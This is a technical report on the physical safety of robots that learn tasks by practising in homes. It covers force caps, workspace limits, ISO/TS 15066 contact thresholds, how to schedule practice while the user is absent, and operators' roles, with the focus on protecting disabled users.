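Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, describe AutoSERL, a method that guards practice with geometric rules instead of a learned model of what is safe. (They are a different team from those behind the Power Knee study and ATACOM.) Someone demonstrates the task once and marks two points on the recorded path. One is a safe place to retreat to. The other is a later point where the tool is in steady contact with the object. Three rules then guide the practice:

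1. **Straying.** The program compares the gripper's position with a stretch of the demonstrated path that slides forward during the episode. If the gripper is more than 20 millimetres from the nearest point on that stretch, and the point does not lie behind it, the program steers the arm to within 5 millimetres of the point.
2. **Getting stuck.** If the arm has progressed less than 5 millimetres along the path in 20 steps, and it is between the two marked points, the program moves it back to the safe point and replays the demonstrated movement from there.
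3. **Letting go.** Once the arm completes an episode with fewer than 10 corrections, the program switches off the other two rules for the rest of training.

The gripper also has to stay inside a small box around its starting position. For opening a drawer, the box measured about 2 by 4.5 by 14 centimetres.

The researchers tested AutoSERL on six tasks that involve contact. A Franka arm inserted a plug and a USB connector. A UR5 arm hung up a clothes hanger, a correction tape and a spoon, and used a hook to pull a drawer open by 5 centimetres. After the training times in the table below, AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test episodes of every task. The table compares it with SERL, the software it builds on, and with HIL-SERL, in which a human operator watches the practice and takes over when the arm goes wrong. SERL and HIL-SERL both started with 20 demonstrations.

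| Task | AutoSERL's training time | SERL's successes after the same time | HIL-SERL's time to reach 50 out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB connector | 8 min | 20 of 50 | 6 min |
| Plug | 8 min | 0 of 50 | 8 min |
| Clothes hanger | 33 min | 0 of 50 | 48 min |
| Correction tape | 25 min | 6 of 50 | 60 min |
| Spoon | 35 min | 0 of 50 | 70 min |
| Drawer | 45 min | 0 of 50 | 45 min |

The rules therefore guided the learner about as well as an attentive operator did. A person still had to record the demonstration, choose the two points and label which attempts succeeded. In a home, the labelling alone would take a carer 45 minutes per drawer, unless a camera could do it.

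Forty-five minutes is short enough to make practice in a home plausible, but the rules protect the learning more than they protect a bystander. The demonstrator steered only around obstacles that were there at the time. If the woman in the wheelchair has since moved her knee ten centimetres, the rule against straying from the demonstrated path may steer the arm into her knee. The rule for getting stuck is better than a plain stop in that the arm backs away, but if her wrist blocked the arm, the program then replays the same movement into her wrist. At ten decisions a second, the arm would also press on her wrist for about two seconds before it retreated.

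Switching the rules off helps the arm learn. On the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined when the corrections continued throughout training. On the plug task, the finished policy took 54 steps, compared with 99 for a deliberately imperfect demonstration. In a home, however, a shortcut may pass over an armrest that the demonstrator deliberately avoided. Using only some of the rules can also hinder learning. When the researchers removed the rule for getting stuck but kept the one against straying, the arm learned less well than with plain SERL, because the corrections could lead it into positions where it was likely to jam.

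The small box and small steps would probably do more to protect a person nearby. Each decision moved the gripper's target by at most 5 millimetres along each axis on the UR5 and 10 on the Franka. At ten decisions a second, the target could move at most 5 or 10 centimetres a second along each axis. Confining the gripper to a box 14 centimetres long for a drawer task can keep it away from someone's knees, provided her chair is where the engineers expected. But the box does not confine the rest of the arm, and an arm with seven joints, like the Franka, can swing its elbow while its gripper stays still.

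A tight boundary can also prevent the twist that frees a stuck drawer. In the plug and USB tasks, the gripper could rotate only about 0.6 degrees in each direction.

### Capping the push

The force limit comes from SERL, which Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, released to make RL on physical robots easier. They wanted a controller "safe enough that the RL algorithm can explore with random actions". Their answer was an impedance controller that acts like a spring and damper between the gripper and a target. The policy moves the target about ten times a second, and the controller updates the force a thousand times a second:

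F = k_p e + k_d ė + F_ff + F_cor

Here e is the gap between the gripper and its target, and ė is how fast the gap is changing. The stiffness k_p and the damping k_d set how strongly the controller responds to each. The last two terms are an optional extra force and a correction for the arm's own motion. (Luo and colleagues define e as actual position minus target. With positive k_p, that would push the arm away from its target, so the sign has to be reversed. The size of the force is the same either way.)

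Suppose the policy puts the target 10 centimetres below a tabletop. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, a value that appears in example code from Franka, the arm's maker, the spring would press on the table with 2,000 × 0.10 = 200 newtons. That is roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram suitcase. SERL prevents this by never letting the controller see a gap larger than a set value Δ. With Δ at 1 centimetre, the spring term cannot exceed

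2,000 N/m × 0.01 m = 20 N

however far away the policy puts the target. SERL's own example code, in the documentation of ROS, a widely used collection of robot software, sets the cap at 5 millimetres, which would give 10 newtons at the same stiffness. It caps each axis separately, so a diagonal push can be up to √3 times as strong, or about 35 newtons with a 1-centimetre cap.

Softening the spring is a simpler way to get a gentle push, but it makes the arm follow its target less accurately. Luo and Xu write in *SERL Franka Controllers* that capping the gap between the arm and its target allows a stiff, accurate controller "without excess force when in contact". A softer spring also may not make the arm yield, because its effective stiffness depends partly on how the policy reacts, as Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) point out in *Tune to Learn*. If the policy moves the target further ahead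 whenever the gripper meets resistance, even a soft spring pushes hard. The cap limits this force too, because it applies after the policy has chosen a target.

The damping term makes the published guarantee much weaker than 20 newtons. Luo and colleagues give the full bound as

k_p Δ + 2 k_d Δ f

where f is the controller's update rate. The factor 2Δf is the fastest the gap could possibly change, from Δ on one side to Δ on the other in a single update. A common choice for the damping is twice the square root of the stiffness, here about 89 newton-seconds per metre. The damping term is then 2 × 89 × 0.01 × 1,000, or about 1,800 newtons, which would be no protection at all.

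An arm is very unlikely to come near that figure, because the target would have to jump 2 centimetres in a thousandth of a second, and SERL smooths the target's motion. If the gap changes at a more realistic 0.1 metres per second, damping adds about 9 newtons. During a steady press the gap is constant, so damping adds nothing. The 20 newtons are therefore a good estimate of how hard the arm can press steadily on something, but not a proven upper limit on every force it can produce.

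The cap also does little to limit speed. Luo and colleagues present this as an advantage because the arm can move fast through free air and is restrained only in contact. With a 5-millimetre cap and 100 updates per decision, the target could in principle advance half a metre in a tenth of a second. If a fast arm hits someone, its momentum produces a force that the spring formula doesn't include. An arm near a person therefore also needs a speed or energy limit, or a policy restricted to small steps.

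The force of a contact also depends on where along the arm it happens. The 20 newtons apply at the gripper. If the gripper is 60 centimetres from the shoulder joint, the joint exerts a torque of 20 × 0.60 = 12 newton-metres. The same torque presses with 12/0.15 = 80 newtons on a hand caught under the upper arm, 15 centimetres from the joint.

The cap works well for its intended purpose. A Franka arm practised inserting a component into a circuit board, where a stiff controller might have bent the pins, and routing a cable through a clip. It learned the first task in 20 minutes and the second in 31, and succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each. Luo and colleagues call the cap crucial for learning such tasks. They aimed to avoid damage to the robot and the objects it handled, and they used a table as the hard surface in their contact test.

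The cap would also help when the stuck drawer suddenly comes loose and the stretched spring accelerates the arm. A spring of 2,000 newtons per metre with a 1-centimetre gap stores ½ × 2,000 × 0.01² = 0.1 joules, enough to bring an arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms to about 0.26 metres per second. With a 10-centimetre gap, it would store a hundred times as much energy. This speed assumes that the policy's target is no further ahead than the cap, because otherwise the arm keeps accelerating. But 20 newtons may also be too weak to free the drawer.

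### Limits copied from a human operator

Setting the cap by hand for each task takes expertise that a household doesn't have. Elstner, Kyrkjebø and Stoelen (2026), in *Combining exploration and imitation in contact-rich task learning*, took the limits from demonstrations instead. Their robot, the GH360, moves six of its seven joints through soft tendons, which yield physically even if the controller reacts late. An ordinary arm imitates a spring in software and may still hit hard if the impact is too quick for the software.

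An operator used a six-way joystick to open a door 20 times, which took about 17 minutes. The program recorded the smallest and largest angle of each joint and the range of current in each motor, which indicates how hard the motor is working. These ranges became the limits for practice. The arm then learned from both the demonstrations and its own attempts, with random noise added to its actions.

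| Method | Door opened in final tests |
|---|---|
| Replaying a recorded demonstration | 28% |
| Imitation alone | 74% |
| RL without demonstrations in its training data | 0% |
| RL with demonstrations | 96% |

Each learning run had 200 practice episodes and took just under four hours, including tests along the way. Across the ten runs, or 2,000 episodes, the system needed human help seven times. It stopped and waited for someone if a motor exceeded its current limit or the arm failed ten times to return to its starting position. Five of the seven interventions came in the runs without demonstrations in the training data, which suggests that exploring close to a known solution is safer. Elstner and colleagues say the numbers are too small to be sure, and they do not know how many of the problems arose during exploration and how many during resets.

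Seven interventions in 2,000 episodes is about one in 286, so a home robot that practised 50 times a day would need help about every six days. That is a modest burden for a carer, but a user who lives alone and cannot reach the arm might have to wait beside a stopped robot until someone came.

Limits taken from demonstrations are loose enough for the task, since a person has completed it within them, but they may not be tight enough to protect a bystander. The limit on motor current is the same wherever the arm is, so the arm can push as hard above someone's lap as it needs to when pressing down a door handle. Because each joint's angle is limited separately, the arm can also reach places the operator never moved it to. The study set no limit on the gripper's position, but Elstner and colleagues suggest confining it to a three-dimensional region around the positions recorded in the demonstrations.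 This would be easy to add and is essential in a home.

### How much force a body tolerates

Engineers usually consult ISO/TS 15066 to judge whether 20 newtons is gentle. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published this technical specification, *Robots and robotic devices*, in 2016 for robots that share a workspace with factory workers. It distinguishes clamping, which ISO calls quasi-static contact, from transient contact, in which the body part "can recoil or retract".

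*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists these values from the specification:

| Body region | Force limit for clamping | Stiffness of the tissue | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |

For contact shorter than half a second, the specification generally allows at least twice the clamping force, because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a long one. It gives no higher limit for a brief blow to the face, however, and its guidance is to prevent contact with the head wherever reasonably possible. A robot that feeds people or wipes their faces cannot avoid such contact.

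A steady push of 20 newtons is well below all of these limits, even the one for the face. The 80 newtons near the shoulder joint would be acceptable on a hand but not on a face. This is encouraging for the capped gap, as long as the contact is blunt and the person resembles the people whose data the limits are based on.

Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly and steadily on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find the point at which pressure became painful, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). The values for brief blows are multiples of the slow-pressure values. The German accident insurers (DGUV), who commissioned the research, report in *Medical/biomechanical requirements* that later experiments measured impacts directly and that the results will be used in the next revision of the standards.

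The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the main safety standard for installing industrial robots, incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066. Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits went into its Annex M unchanged. The British edition, BSI's *Robotics* (2025), labels that annex "informative", meaning that it gives guidance rather than requirements. The standard assumes that the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes healthcare, household products, service robots and aids for people with physical impairments. Several of these exclusions apply to a wheelchair-mounted robot arm, and applying the contact limits in any home means using them outside the standard's scope.

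### Why clamping values suit someone who cannot recoil

The higher limits for brief contact assume that the contact ends quickly. A factory worker pulls away when he feels the arm touch him. If the woman in the wheelchair cannot pull away, the contact lasts until the robot retreats, which may take longer than half a second. Under AutoSERL's rule for getting stuck, it would take about two seconds.

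Zanella and colleagues show how much this matters in a collision. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, the spring being the soft tissue. Some of the robot's energy compresses the tissue, and the force peaks when the compression is greatest. Setting the energy of the impact equal to the energy stored in the tissue gives

½ μ v² = F² / 2k, so v = F / √(k μ)

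where v is the highest safe speed, F the force limit and k the stiffness of the tissue. The combined mass μ is m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H), for a robot of effective mass m_R and a body part of effective mass m_H. A hand that is free to move has a small m_H, so it gives way and absorbs less energy. A trapped hand behaves as if it were infinitely heavy, and μ rises to the full mass of the robot.

For a 3-kilogram arm and a free hand, μ is 3 × 0.6 / 3.6 = 0.5 kilograms. For a trapped hand, it is 3 kilograms. The highest safe speeds are then:

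| How the engineer treats the hand | Force limit | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Free to recoil, brief contact | 280 N | 1.45 m/s |
| Clamping force limit, but hand still assumed to recoil | 140 N | 0.72 m/s |
| Clamping force limit, hand unable to move | 140 N | 0.30 m/s |

The middle row shows a mistake that engineers could easily make. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force for clamping but does not change the masses in the collision model. An engineer who changes only the force limit would therefore let the arm move more than twice as fast as it should. The researchers recommend the calculation in the last row whenever a body part cannot move.

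The specification already sets the effective mass of the thighs, knees and lower legs to the mass of the whole body, because a standing worker's legs cannot recoil. The same reasoning applies to a head against a headrest or a forearm on a tray.

It also affects the energy limits described earlier. In this model, SARA shield's limit of 0.11 joules for the face corresponds to a force of about 128 newtons, nearly twice the clamping value of 65 newtons. Keeping the force on an immobile face below 65 newtons would require an energy limit of about 0.03 joules. An arm with an effective mass of 4.3 kilograms would then have to slow from about 0.23 to 0.11 metres per second.

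The clamping values are stricter than necessary for an arm that hangs free, since even a paralysed arm swings when something knocks it. But to use looser limits, the robot would have to know at each moment which parts of the user's body could swing and which lay against something. Assuming that nothing can swing avoids this problem. It makes the robot somewhat slower, but that matters little during practice, when nobody is waiting for it to finish.

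### Bodies that the measurements leave out

Even the clamping values may be too high for some users. According to DGUV, the permitted strain can be based on the onset of pain or of injury, such as swelling or a small bruise, depending on the risk. In healthy people, pain usually begins well before injury, so a limit based on pain leaves a safety margin. The Mainz measurements cannot show how much of that margin remains for a person with brittle bones. Long-term paralysis often weakens leg bones so much that an ordinary transfer from bed to chair can break one.

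A hand without feeling has no pain threshold, so a limit for it would have to come from injury data. Twenty newtons on the forearm is harmless for a few seconds, but pressure that lasts for hours can damage skin at forces nobody would call painful. Someone with normal sensation would complain long before then. The robot therefore needs a limit on how long it may press, as well as how hard.

Fragile skin can also tear when something drags across it, even lightly. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft report on contact with moving machinery, classifies sliding contact separately because it pulls on the skin as well as pressing on it. This category would be useful for robots that wash or dress people, but ISO sent the draft back to its committee and has not published it.

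The figures for body mass may not fit either. The only source on body mass in the 2016 specification's bibliography is a 1988 report on male military aviators. An arm with wasted muscle is lighter than an aviator's, so it would recoil more easily if it were free, but it also has less muscle to cushion the bone, so the same blow would produce a higher force.

The existing values will probably change. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists an ISO project, begun in June 2025, to replace the 2016 specification with a new standard. Its first part covers thresholds and data on the human body. Until someone measures people with the relevant conditions, a manufacturer of assistive arms should treat the existing values as upper bounds and ask a clinician how far below them to stay for each user.

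### Hazards that a force cap does not cover

The force limits assume blunt contact, but pain depends on pressure, which is force divided by area. Zanella and colleagues note that the tabulated forces assume a contact area of at most one square centimetre, and that the permitted force is proportional to the area. If the corner of a hook touches a hand over a tenth of a square centimetre, the limit falls from 140 to 14 newtons; for the face, it falls from 65 to 6.5. Both reduced limits are below the 20 newtons that the capped gap allows, so a cap that is safe for a padded gripper may be unsafe when the gripper holds a fork.

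A force limit does not make a robot safe if it is holding a blade. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asks whether a force-limited robot may handle a knife beside a person. Heat is a similar problem, because scalding soup burns without any force. The simplest remedy during practice is to keep hot and sharp objects out of the gripper, as 1X does with its NEO robot, though the user's tasks may require them later.

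The cap also does not cover objects the arm drops. A half-kilogram mug that falls 40 centimetres lands with about 2 joules of energy, four times SARA shield's limit for a hand and more than its limit for the chest. A low cap on grip force could make a drop more likely, because the gripper would hold the mug less firmly.

Workspace limits have a different weakness when the arm is on a wheelchair. Engineers usually define the boundary relative to the arm's base, so it moves with the chair. A boundary that enclosed only a drawer in the morning may enclose the head of someone lying in bed after the chair turns. A chair rolling forward at 0.5 metres per second also adds that speed to the arm's. The capped gap still limits how hard the controller pushes, but once a joint reaches the end of its range, the chair's motors push the arm, with the weight of the chair and its user adding to the impact.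 The chair should therefore lock its wheels during practice. European machinery law requires machines that keep learning to stay within a defined movement space, so manufacturers will have to decide how to define that space for a moving base.

A boundary, like a minimum distance, cannot keep the robot away from its user when the task is to feed her or put on her socks. Inside the boundary, only the limits on force, speed and time protect her, and these must be safe for the most delicate thing the robot can reach. A force cap low enough to be safe for her face may be too low for pulling a sock over her heel. Engineers could set a separate cap for each region, but the robot would then have to locate her face, which would require the cameras and body models that fixed limits were meant to avoid.

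## Practice while the user is away

While the user is out, a robot at home cannot hit or clamp her, so it can pull harder on a stuck drawer than it could with her knees nearby. It may have only a few hours a week for this, so it has to choose carefully what to practise.

### Choosing which skill to practise

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Kumar, Silver and colleagues, 2024) divides a robot's day into task time, when it carries out requests, and free time, when it chooses its own actions. The robot starts with a library of skills, such as picking, placing and sweeping, and a planner that combines them into longer tasks. Each skill has a few adjustable numbers that set, for example, the speed of a sweep or where the gripper releases an object.

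The robot practises to find better values for these numbers. It cannot change the skills themselves, and the researchers give safety as one possible reason. During practice, it uses the values it has learned to choose half the time and draws from a range supplied by engineers the other half. It may therefore sweep too fast or too slowly, but it cannot turn the sweep into a different kind of movement. Similarly, the tuner for the powered knee could change four settings but not the controller that moved the joint.

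Kumar and colleagues call the chance that a skill works its competence. If a task needs several skills in a row, the chance that all of them work the first time is the product of their competences. (This assumes that each skill's chance doesn't depend on how the previous one went, which is not always true. An awkward grasp can spoil the placing that follows.) To choose a skill to practise, the robot goes through three steps:

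1. **Estimate.** It works out each skill's current competence from its record of successes and failures.
2. **Extrapolate.** It predicts the competence after a little more practice, assuming that the skill's best recent improvement will happen again.
3. **Situate.** It calculates how much that improvement would raise its success at the tasks people have been giving it.

The robot then practises the skill with the largest predicted benefit. Suppose the user often asks for socks. The robot's competence is 0.5 at opening the drawer, 0.9 at picking up the socks and 0.9 at placing them on her tray, so the whole task works 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 41% of the time. If practice would raise the drawer skill to 0.6, the task would work about 49% of the time. Raising the picking skill to only 0.92 would leave the task at about 41%, so the robot practises opening the drawer. It might be even worse at drawing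 the curtains, but it doesn't practise that skill if nobody asks for it.

Some skills cannot improve with practice, so the simpler rule of always practising the weakest skill can waste the robot's time. In one of the tests, the robot had to leave a ball on a slanted table, where the ball rolls off however carefully the robot places it. A robot following that rule would keep trying to place the ball directly on the table. The robot can succeed by putting a ring on the rough left side of the table and then setting the ball inside the ring.

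The researchers tested their method on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics with an arm on its back. Besides the ball task, Spot had to move two toys from a table into a bin. It learned each task from scratch five times, with three tests at each stage of each run, so every percentage below comes from 15 tests.

| Skills carried out so far | Ball left on the slanted table | Toys put in the bin |
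|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 53% |
| 120 | 20% | 93% |
| 240 | 80% | 93% |

Each learning run took between one and three hours, short enough to fit into an afternoon out. The robot also set up its own practice, so nobody had to put the objects back. It sometimes had to carry out 19 other skills before it could do a single sweep.

But the researchers had prepared the rooms. They fitted wheels to a chair so that Spot could drag it, printed a better grip for the brush, and added small blocks to stop the ring from sliding off the table. They also marked on a map where the robot was allowed to walk. If the robot could not find a missing object after more than ten looks around, a researcher steered it to the object, but in an empty home the object would stay lost. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that their work assumes robots should learn during deployment, and say that whether they should depends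 on the setting.

### Planning for a known number of attempts

This selection rule is greedy, meaning it looks only one round of practice ahead. Vats, Harithas and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberate Practice*, point out that a robot often knows in advance how much free time it will have. They treat this time as a practice budget, a fixed number of episodes to divide among the skills.

They use a small example to show how greedy practice fails. A robot can earn 1 point by using skill 1, or 4 points by using skill 2 and then skill 3. Each skill works 10% of the time and gains 10 percentage points with every episode of practice. The robot has 20 episodes. Its expected reward is now 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 points from the first goal, or 0.1 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.04 from the second. One episode of practice would change the value of the goal it serves as follows:

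- skill 1: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points
- skill 2: 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.08 points
- skill 3: 0.1 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.08 points

The greedy robot practises skill 1, and the same comparison leads it to choose skill 1 again in the next episode. After nine episodes the skill works every time and earns 1 point. One more episode on skill 2 or 3 would not make the second goal worth more than 1 point, so the greedy rule gives the robot no reason to practise either, even though it has 11 episodes left. If it had spent nine episodes each on skills 2 and 3, both would work every time and it would earn 4 points.

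The best choice depends on the number of practice episodes available. With six episodes, practising skill 1 gives 0.7 points, while splitting the episodes evenly between skills 2 and 3 gives 0.4 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.64. With eight episodes, practising skill 1 gives 0.9 points, while the even split gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1. A robot that cannot predict whether its user will be out for six episodes or eight therefore cannot determine which skill to practise first.

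The program that Vats and colleagues propose predicts each skill's competence after b episodes of practice:

predicted competence = min(1, p + Δ × b)

Here p is the current competence and Δ is the average gain per episode so far. The program then searches for the division of the budget that gives the highest expected reward. The researchers prove that it finds this division, but the result is only as good as the predictions. If they are too optimistic, the robot may spend the user's whole outing on a chore it has no time to master and be no more useful when the user comes home.

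In the physical test, a robot with two Franka arms could earn 1 point for making toast or 2 for heating oatmeal in a microwave. Toast required one new skill, pressing the toaster's lever, while oatmeal required two, opening and closing the microwave door. With a budget of 30 episodes the robot learned to make toast, and with 60 it learned to microwave oatmeal. It practised in rounds of six attempts, each with different values for the movement, and used the best three to choose the values for the next round. A budget of 30 episodes therefore allowed only five rounds.

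A simulated arm showed the same pattern when it put objects away in a chest of drawers, where lower drawers earned more points but were harder to use. It learned to use the top drawer with 100 episodes, the middle one with 150 and the bottom one with 250. The greedy methods practised for the top drawer regardless of how many episodes they had.

Vats and colleagues made the physical practice safer by limiting the range of stiffness and related settings that the robot could try. They also rewarded it for using as little force as possible.

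### How much time absence provides

If the user is away for six hours a week and an episode takes two minutes, the robot gets 6 × 60 / 2 = 180 episodes a week. One hour would cover the 30 episodes for toast, and two hours would cover the 60 for oatmeal. A robot whose user never goes out gets no episodes.

Two minutes is a reasonable guess for opening and closing a drawer, but some skills take far longer to set up. Spot averaged 15 to 45 seconds per skill. At that pace, a sweep that needs 19 other skills first would take 5 to 15 minutes, and six hours would allow only 24 to 72 sweeps. The robot must also stop early enough to tidy up. A partner or child may still be home while the user is out.

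Only a robot that stays behind, such as a mobile robot or an arm fixed to a kitchen counter, can practise while the user is out. The arm on the wheelchair leaves with her.

Surveys of older people suggest how many users would give a robot little or no time to practise alone at home. Choi, Fons and colleagues (2025), in *Associations of Homebound State in Older Adults With Neighborhood Social Cohesion*, analysed interviews with 5,593 Americans aged 65 and over. They estimate that 4.9% went outside no more than once a week in 2022 and a further 11.6% went out two to four days a week. These figures probably miss many of the most disabled people, because the researchers left out nursing homes and anyone who needed someone else to answer for them. Vences, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Homebound Older Adults and Transportation Barriers to Social and Community Activities*, found that 5.2%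 of older Americans were homebound in 2023. *Homebound older adults who live independently in rural Japan* reports a share of 10.4% in 2021, although the pandemic probably kept some people indoors.

Most older people do not need an assistive robot, so figures for people with disabilities are more relevant. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Travel Patterns of American Adults with Disabilities* (2026) covers people with a condition that makes it difficult to travel outside the home. In the 2022 survey, 40.2% of those aged 18 to 64 made no trip on the survey day, and neither did 57.1% of those aged 65 and over. Among people without such a condition, the figures were 21.2% and 31.2%. These figures cover a single day, so they do not show how many users would give a robot no time at all to practise alone, but many would clearly give it less than people without such a condition would. Fewer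 than one in ten people with these conditions used a powered wheelchair or scooter, so the people who most need a robot arm may go out even less.

The time a robot has to practice while its user is away can also shrink after delivery. Zhang (2026), in *Family structure and transitions into and out of homeboundness*, followed older Americans from 2011 to 2024. From one round of interviews to the next, 12.2% of those who were independent became homebound, while 60.1% of those who were homebound stayed so and 23.6% became independent again. Zhang counts anyone who needs help or a device to leave home as homebound, so some of these people may still go out often. Even so, a company should not assume that a user who is out for six hours a week now will still be out that much next year.

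### Another room, or the night

If the user seldom leaves home, the robot could practise in another room. A closed door protects her even if the robot misjudges its own position, which a boundary on a map does not. She could also call for help if she heard a crash or smelled smoke. However, the robot could practise only with what is in that room, and the sock drawer is probably in her bedroom. The door would also need a lock, or a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the door.

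The robot has much more time to practise at night. Eight hours a night is 56 hours a week, enough for 1,680 two-minute episodes. Night may also be the only time the arm on the wheelchair can practise, in the next room while its user is in bed. But the chair usually has to charge overnight, and she may need it in an emergency. The noise could keep her awake, and anyone else in the home would be asleep and slow to notice a fire. A carer who gets up in the dark could also walk into a moving arm. A robot that practises at night should therefore stay in a closed room and do only quiet tasks that don't involve heat or water.

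### What can go wrong in an empty home

The robot's worst mistake would be to conclude that the home is empty when it is not. An outing may end early, or the user may cancel it because she feels ill. Her phone's location shows only where the phone is. A motion sensor can miss someone who is lying still, as users who cannot move away from the robot often are.

If the system wrongly judges the home to be empty in one session out of 1,000 and the robot practises three times a week, the chance of at least one such error in a year is about 14%. The last person to leave should therefore confirm that nobody is inside, and the robot should stop if an outside door opens. The force caps should also stay on. Keeping them on gives up some of the benefit of practising in an empty home, but it means that a wrong guess need not injure anyone.

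A visitor such as a cleaner or a neighbour with a key may not know that the robot is practising. Pets are a different problem because the shields described earlier track human bodies. A cat is small and can run much faster than the 2 metres per second that one of those shields assumes for a person. The simplest solution is to keep pets out of the room.

Small mistakes with heat or water can cause serious damage. A robot that practises with a toaster may press the lever 30 times while nobody is there to smell burning. Unplugging the toaster prevents this but can spoil the practice. Many models hold the lever down with an electromagnet that needs power, so the lever would spring back up and the robot would record a failure even if it had pressed correctly. A microwave is easier to practise with safely, since it can usually stay unplugged while the robot opens and closes its door. A robot should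 not practise with taps unless a sensor can shut off the water.

The robot could take a picture of the room before it starts, compare the room with the picture at the end, and put back whatever has moved, so that the user doesn't run into a half-open drawer or socks on the floor. If it cannot find something or close the drawer, it should message the user before she enters the room.

The user may also need the robot as soon as she returns. By then its battery may be flat, its gripper may be stuck behind a drawer handle, or it may have become worse at the task, as the air hockey arm did before it improved. The robot should therefore finish early, recharge, and keep its previous settings until the new ones pass a set of tests.

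### What operators still had to do

If something goes wrong in an empty home, nobody is there to help. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, give a good idea of how often a capable robot still needs that help. They had a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs its own programs, learn six tasks on two physical robots without demonstrations. The agent revised its programs and notes after each attempt, but the language model did not change. This is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, but the robots still tried movements whose results nobody knew in advance.

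A separate control program, which the agent could not alter, enforced the safety measures. The robots moved only while an operator had armed them, and disarming a robot stopped it at once. Before each movement, the program checked that the robot would stay within its workspace and joint limits and would not hit itself. On the larger robot, which has wheels and two arms, it also checked the load on the joints. It refused any command that broke a limit and told the agent which one.

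An operator had to help with every task:

| Task | What the operator did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cube under one of four cups | Hid the cube, shuffled the cups and reset the scene | Three successes in a row without help, among 12 trials |
| Put a banana in an air fryer | Reset the scene and took the banana out of a basket that the arm could not reach into | Four of the program's nine runs succeeded without help or interruption |
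| Wipe up soy sauce | Poured the sauce, washed the towel and added soap | The last two trials cleaned the table without help |
| Fit pegs into tight holes | Taped down the board and pulled out pegs that the robot could not remove | All three pegs fitted, under supervision throughout |
| Take apart and rebuild a wooden tower | Reset the pieces once, restarted or re-homed the gripper twice and moved a piece that was out of reach | The last full cycle needed no help |
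| Tidy a corner of a laboratory | Reset the scene before each trial, gave advice and re-armed the robot after faults | All three trials completed with the operator's help |

The safety checks did not prevent every collision. On the air fryer task, the arm's elbow hit a camera, which ended the run with a safety stop. The agent then restricted itself to postures that kept the arm away from the cameras. While tidying, the wheeled robot hit a cabinet with its base during a turn, and from then on the agent checked the area the base would sweep. These rules are sensible, but the agent wrote each one only after a collision. In an empty home, a first collision might break a vase and end the day's practice.

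The agent sometimes avoided an accident by asking for help. It refused to pick up a banana because the arm would have passed within about a centimetre of a camera, and it asked the operator to move the banana. A robot practising alone would have to skip that attempt.

A remote operator in a control centre could take over some of this work by arming the robot, watching through its cameras and stopping it. This might also help a company meet its legal duty of supervision. But the operator could not wash a towel or pull out a jammed peg by hand.

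The wooden tower is the most encouraging case for unattended practice because rebuilding it resets the task. In the final cycle, the robot took the tower apart in about eight minutes and rebuilt it in about eleven. Opening and closing a drawer, or taking a cup out of a cupboard and putting it back, has the same advantage. Wiping up a spill does not, because someone has to make a new spill before each attempt.

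The agent could do much of its planning while the user is at home and the arm is still, which would leave more of the time she is away for movement. When the agent first completed the air fryer task, it spent 72 minutes working out what to do, while the robot spent only about three minutes carrying out commands.

### Acting near people after practising alone

Even if practice in an empty home goes perfectly, the robot will later use what it has learned around people. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) argue in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* that a robot trained in isolation may behave in unexpected and dangerous ways around people, because its training does not represent the place where it will work. A robot that practises while the user is away may likewise learn to swing its arm through the space where the user's head will be, because nothing in its practice penalises that movement.

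Their remedy is to begin with weak motors in the new setting and allow more strength only as the robot proves itself. They limit the expected damage with this rule:

unsafe rate × torque limit ≤ D

The unsafe rate is the share of time in which the robot breaks a safety rule, and D is the expected damage that the engineers will accept. Before each change, the program predicts the unsafe rate by taking the measured rate and adding the largest increase the change could cause. It divides D by this predicted rate to set the new torque limit. With D at 0.5, a predicted rate of 50% allows 1 newton-metre of torque at each joint, and a rate of 20% allows 2.5.

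Held and colleagues tested this on a PR2, a research robot, which had to swirl a full cup of almonds without spilling. It had learned the task in simulation and continued to learn on the physical arm. With the adjustable torque limit, it dropped an average of 7.8 almonds in about eight minutes, compared with 18.2 without torque limits. This supports using the method to reduce spills, but the test did not involve people.

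In a home, the rule would treat the robot's unsafe rate near its user as unknown when she returns, however well the robot did alone. The robot would have to restart with a low torque limit and slowly earn increases. In the simulated tests, the limit could rise by at most 5% after every five episodes. At that rate, going from 0.1 to 3 newton-metres would take at least 350 episodes, all with the user present. The rule also assumes that damage grows in proportion to torque, so it does not account for how long an arm presses on a trapped wrist.

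The best reply to the objection is that some skills do not involve the user's body. How hard to pull a drawer and where to grip its handle depend on the drawer, which doesn't change when she comes home. The fixed skills that Kumar and colleagues use allow the robot to learn the force of the pull separately, while she is out. When she is back, a shield that tracks her position can decide whether there is room to pull.

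Practicing while the user is away does not remove all risk, because the robot may learn to pull the drawer open so fast that it would hit her knees. Engineers could reduce this risk by treating the places where she usually sits or lies as occupied even when she is away. An attempt would count as a failure if the drawer entered one of those spaces, so the robot would have to learn a pull that stays out of them.

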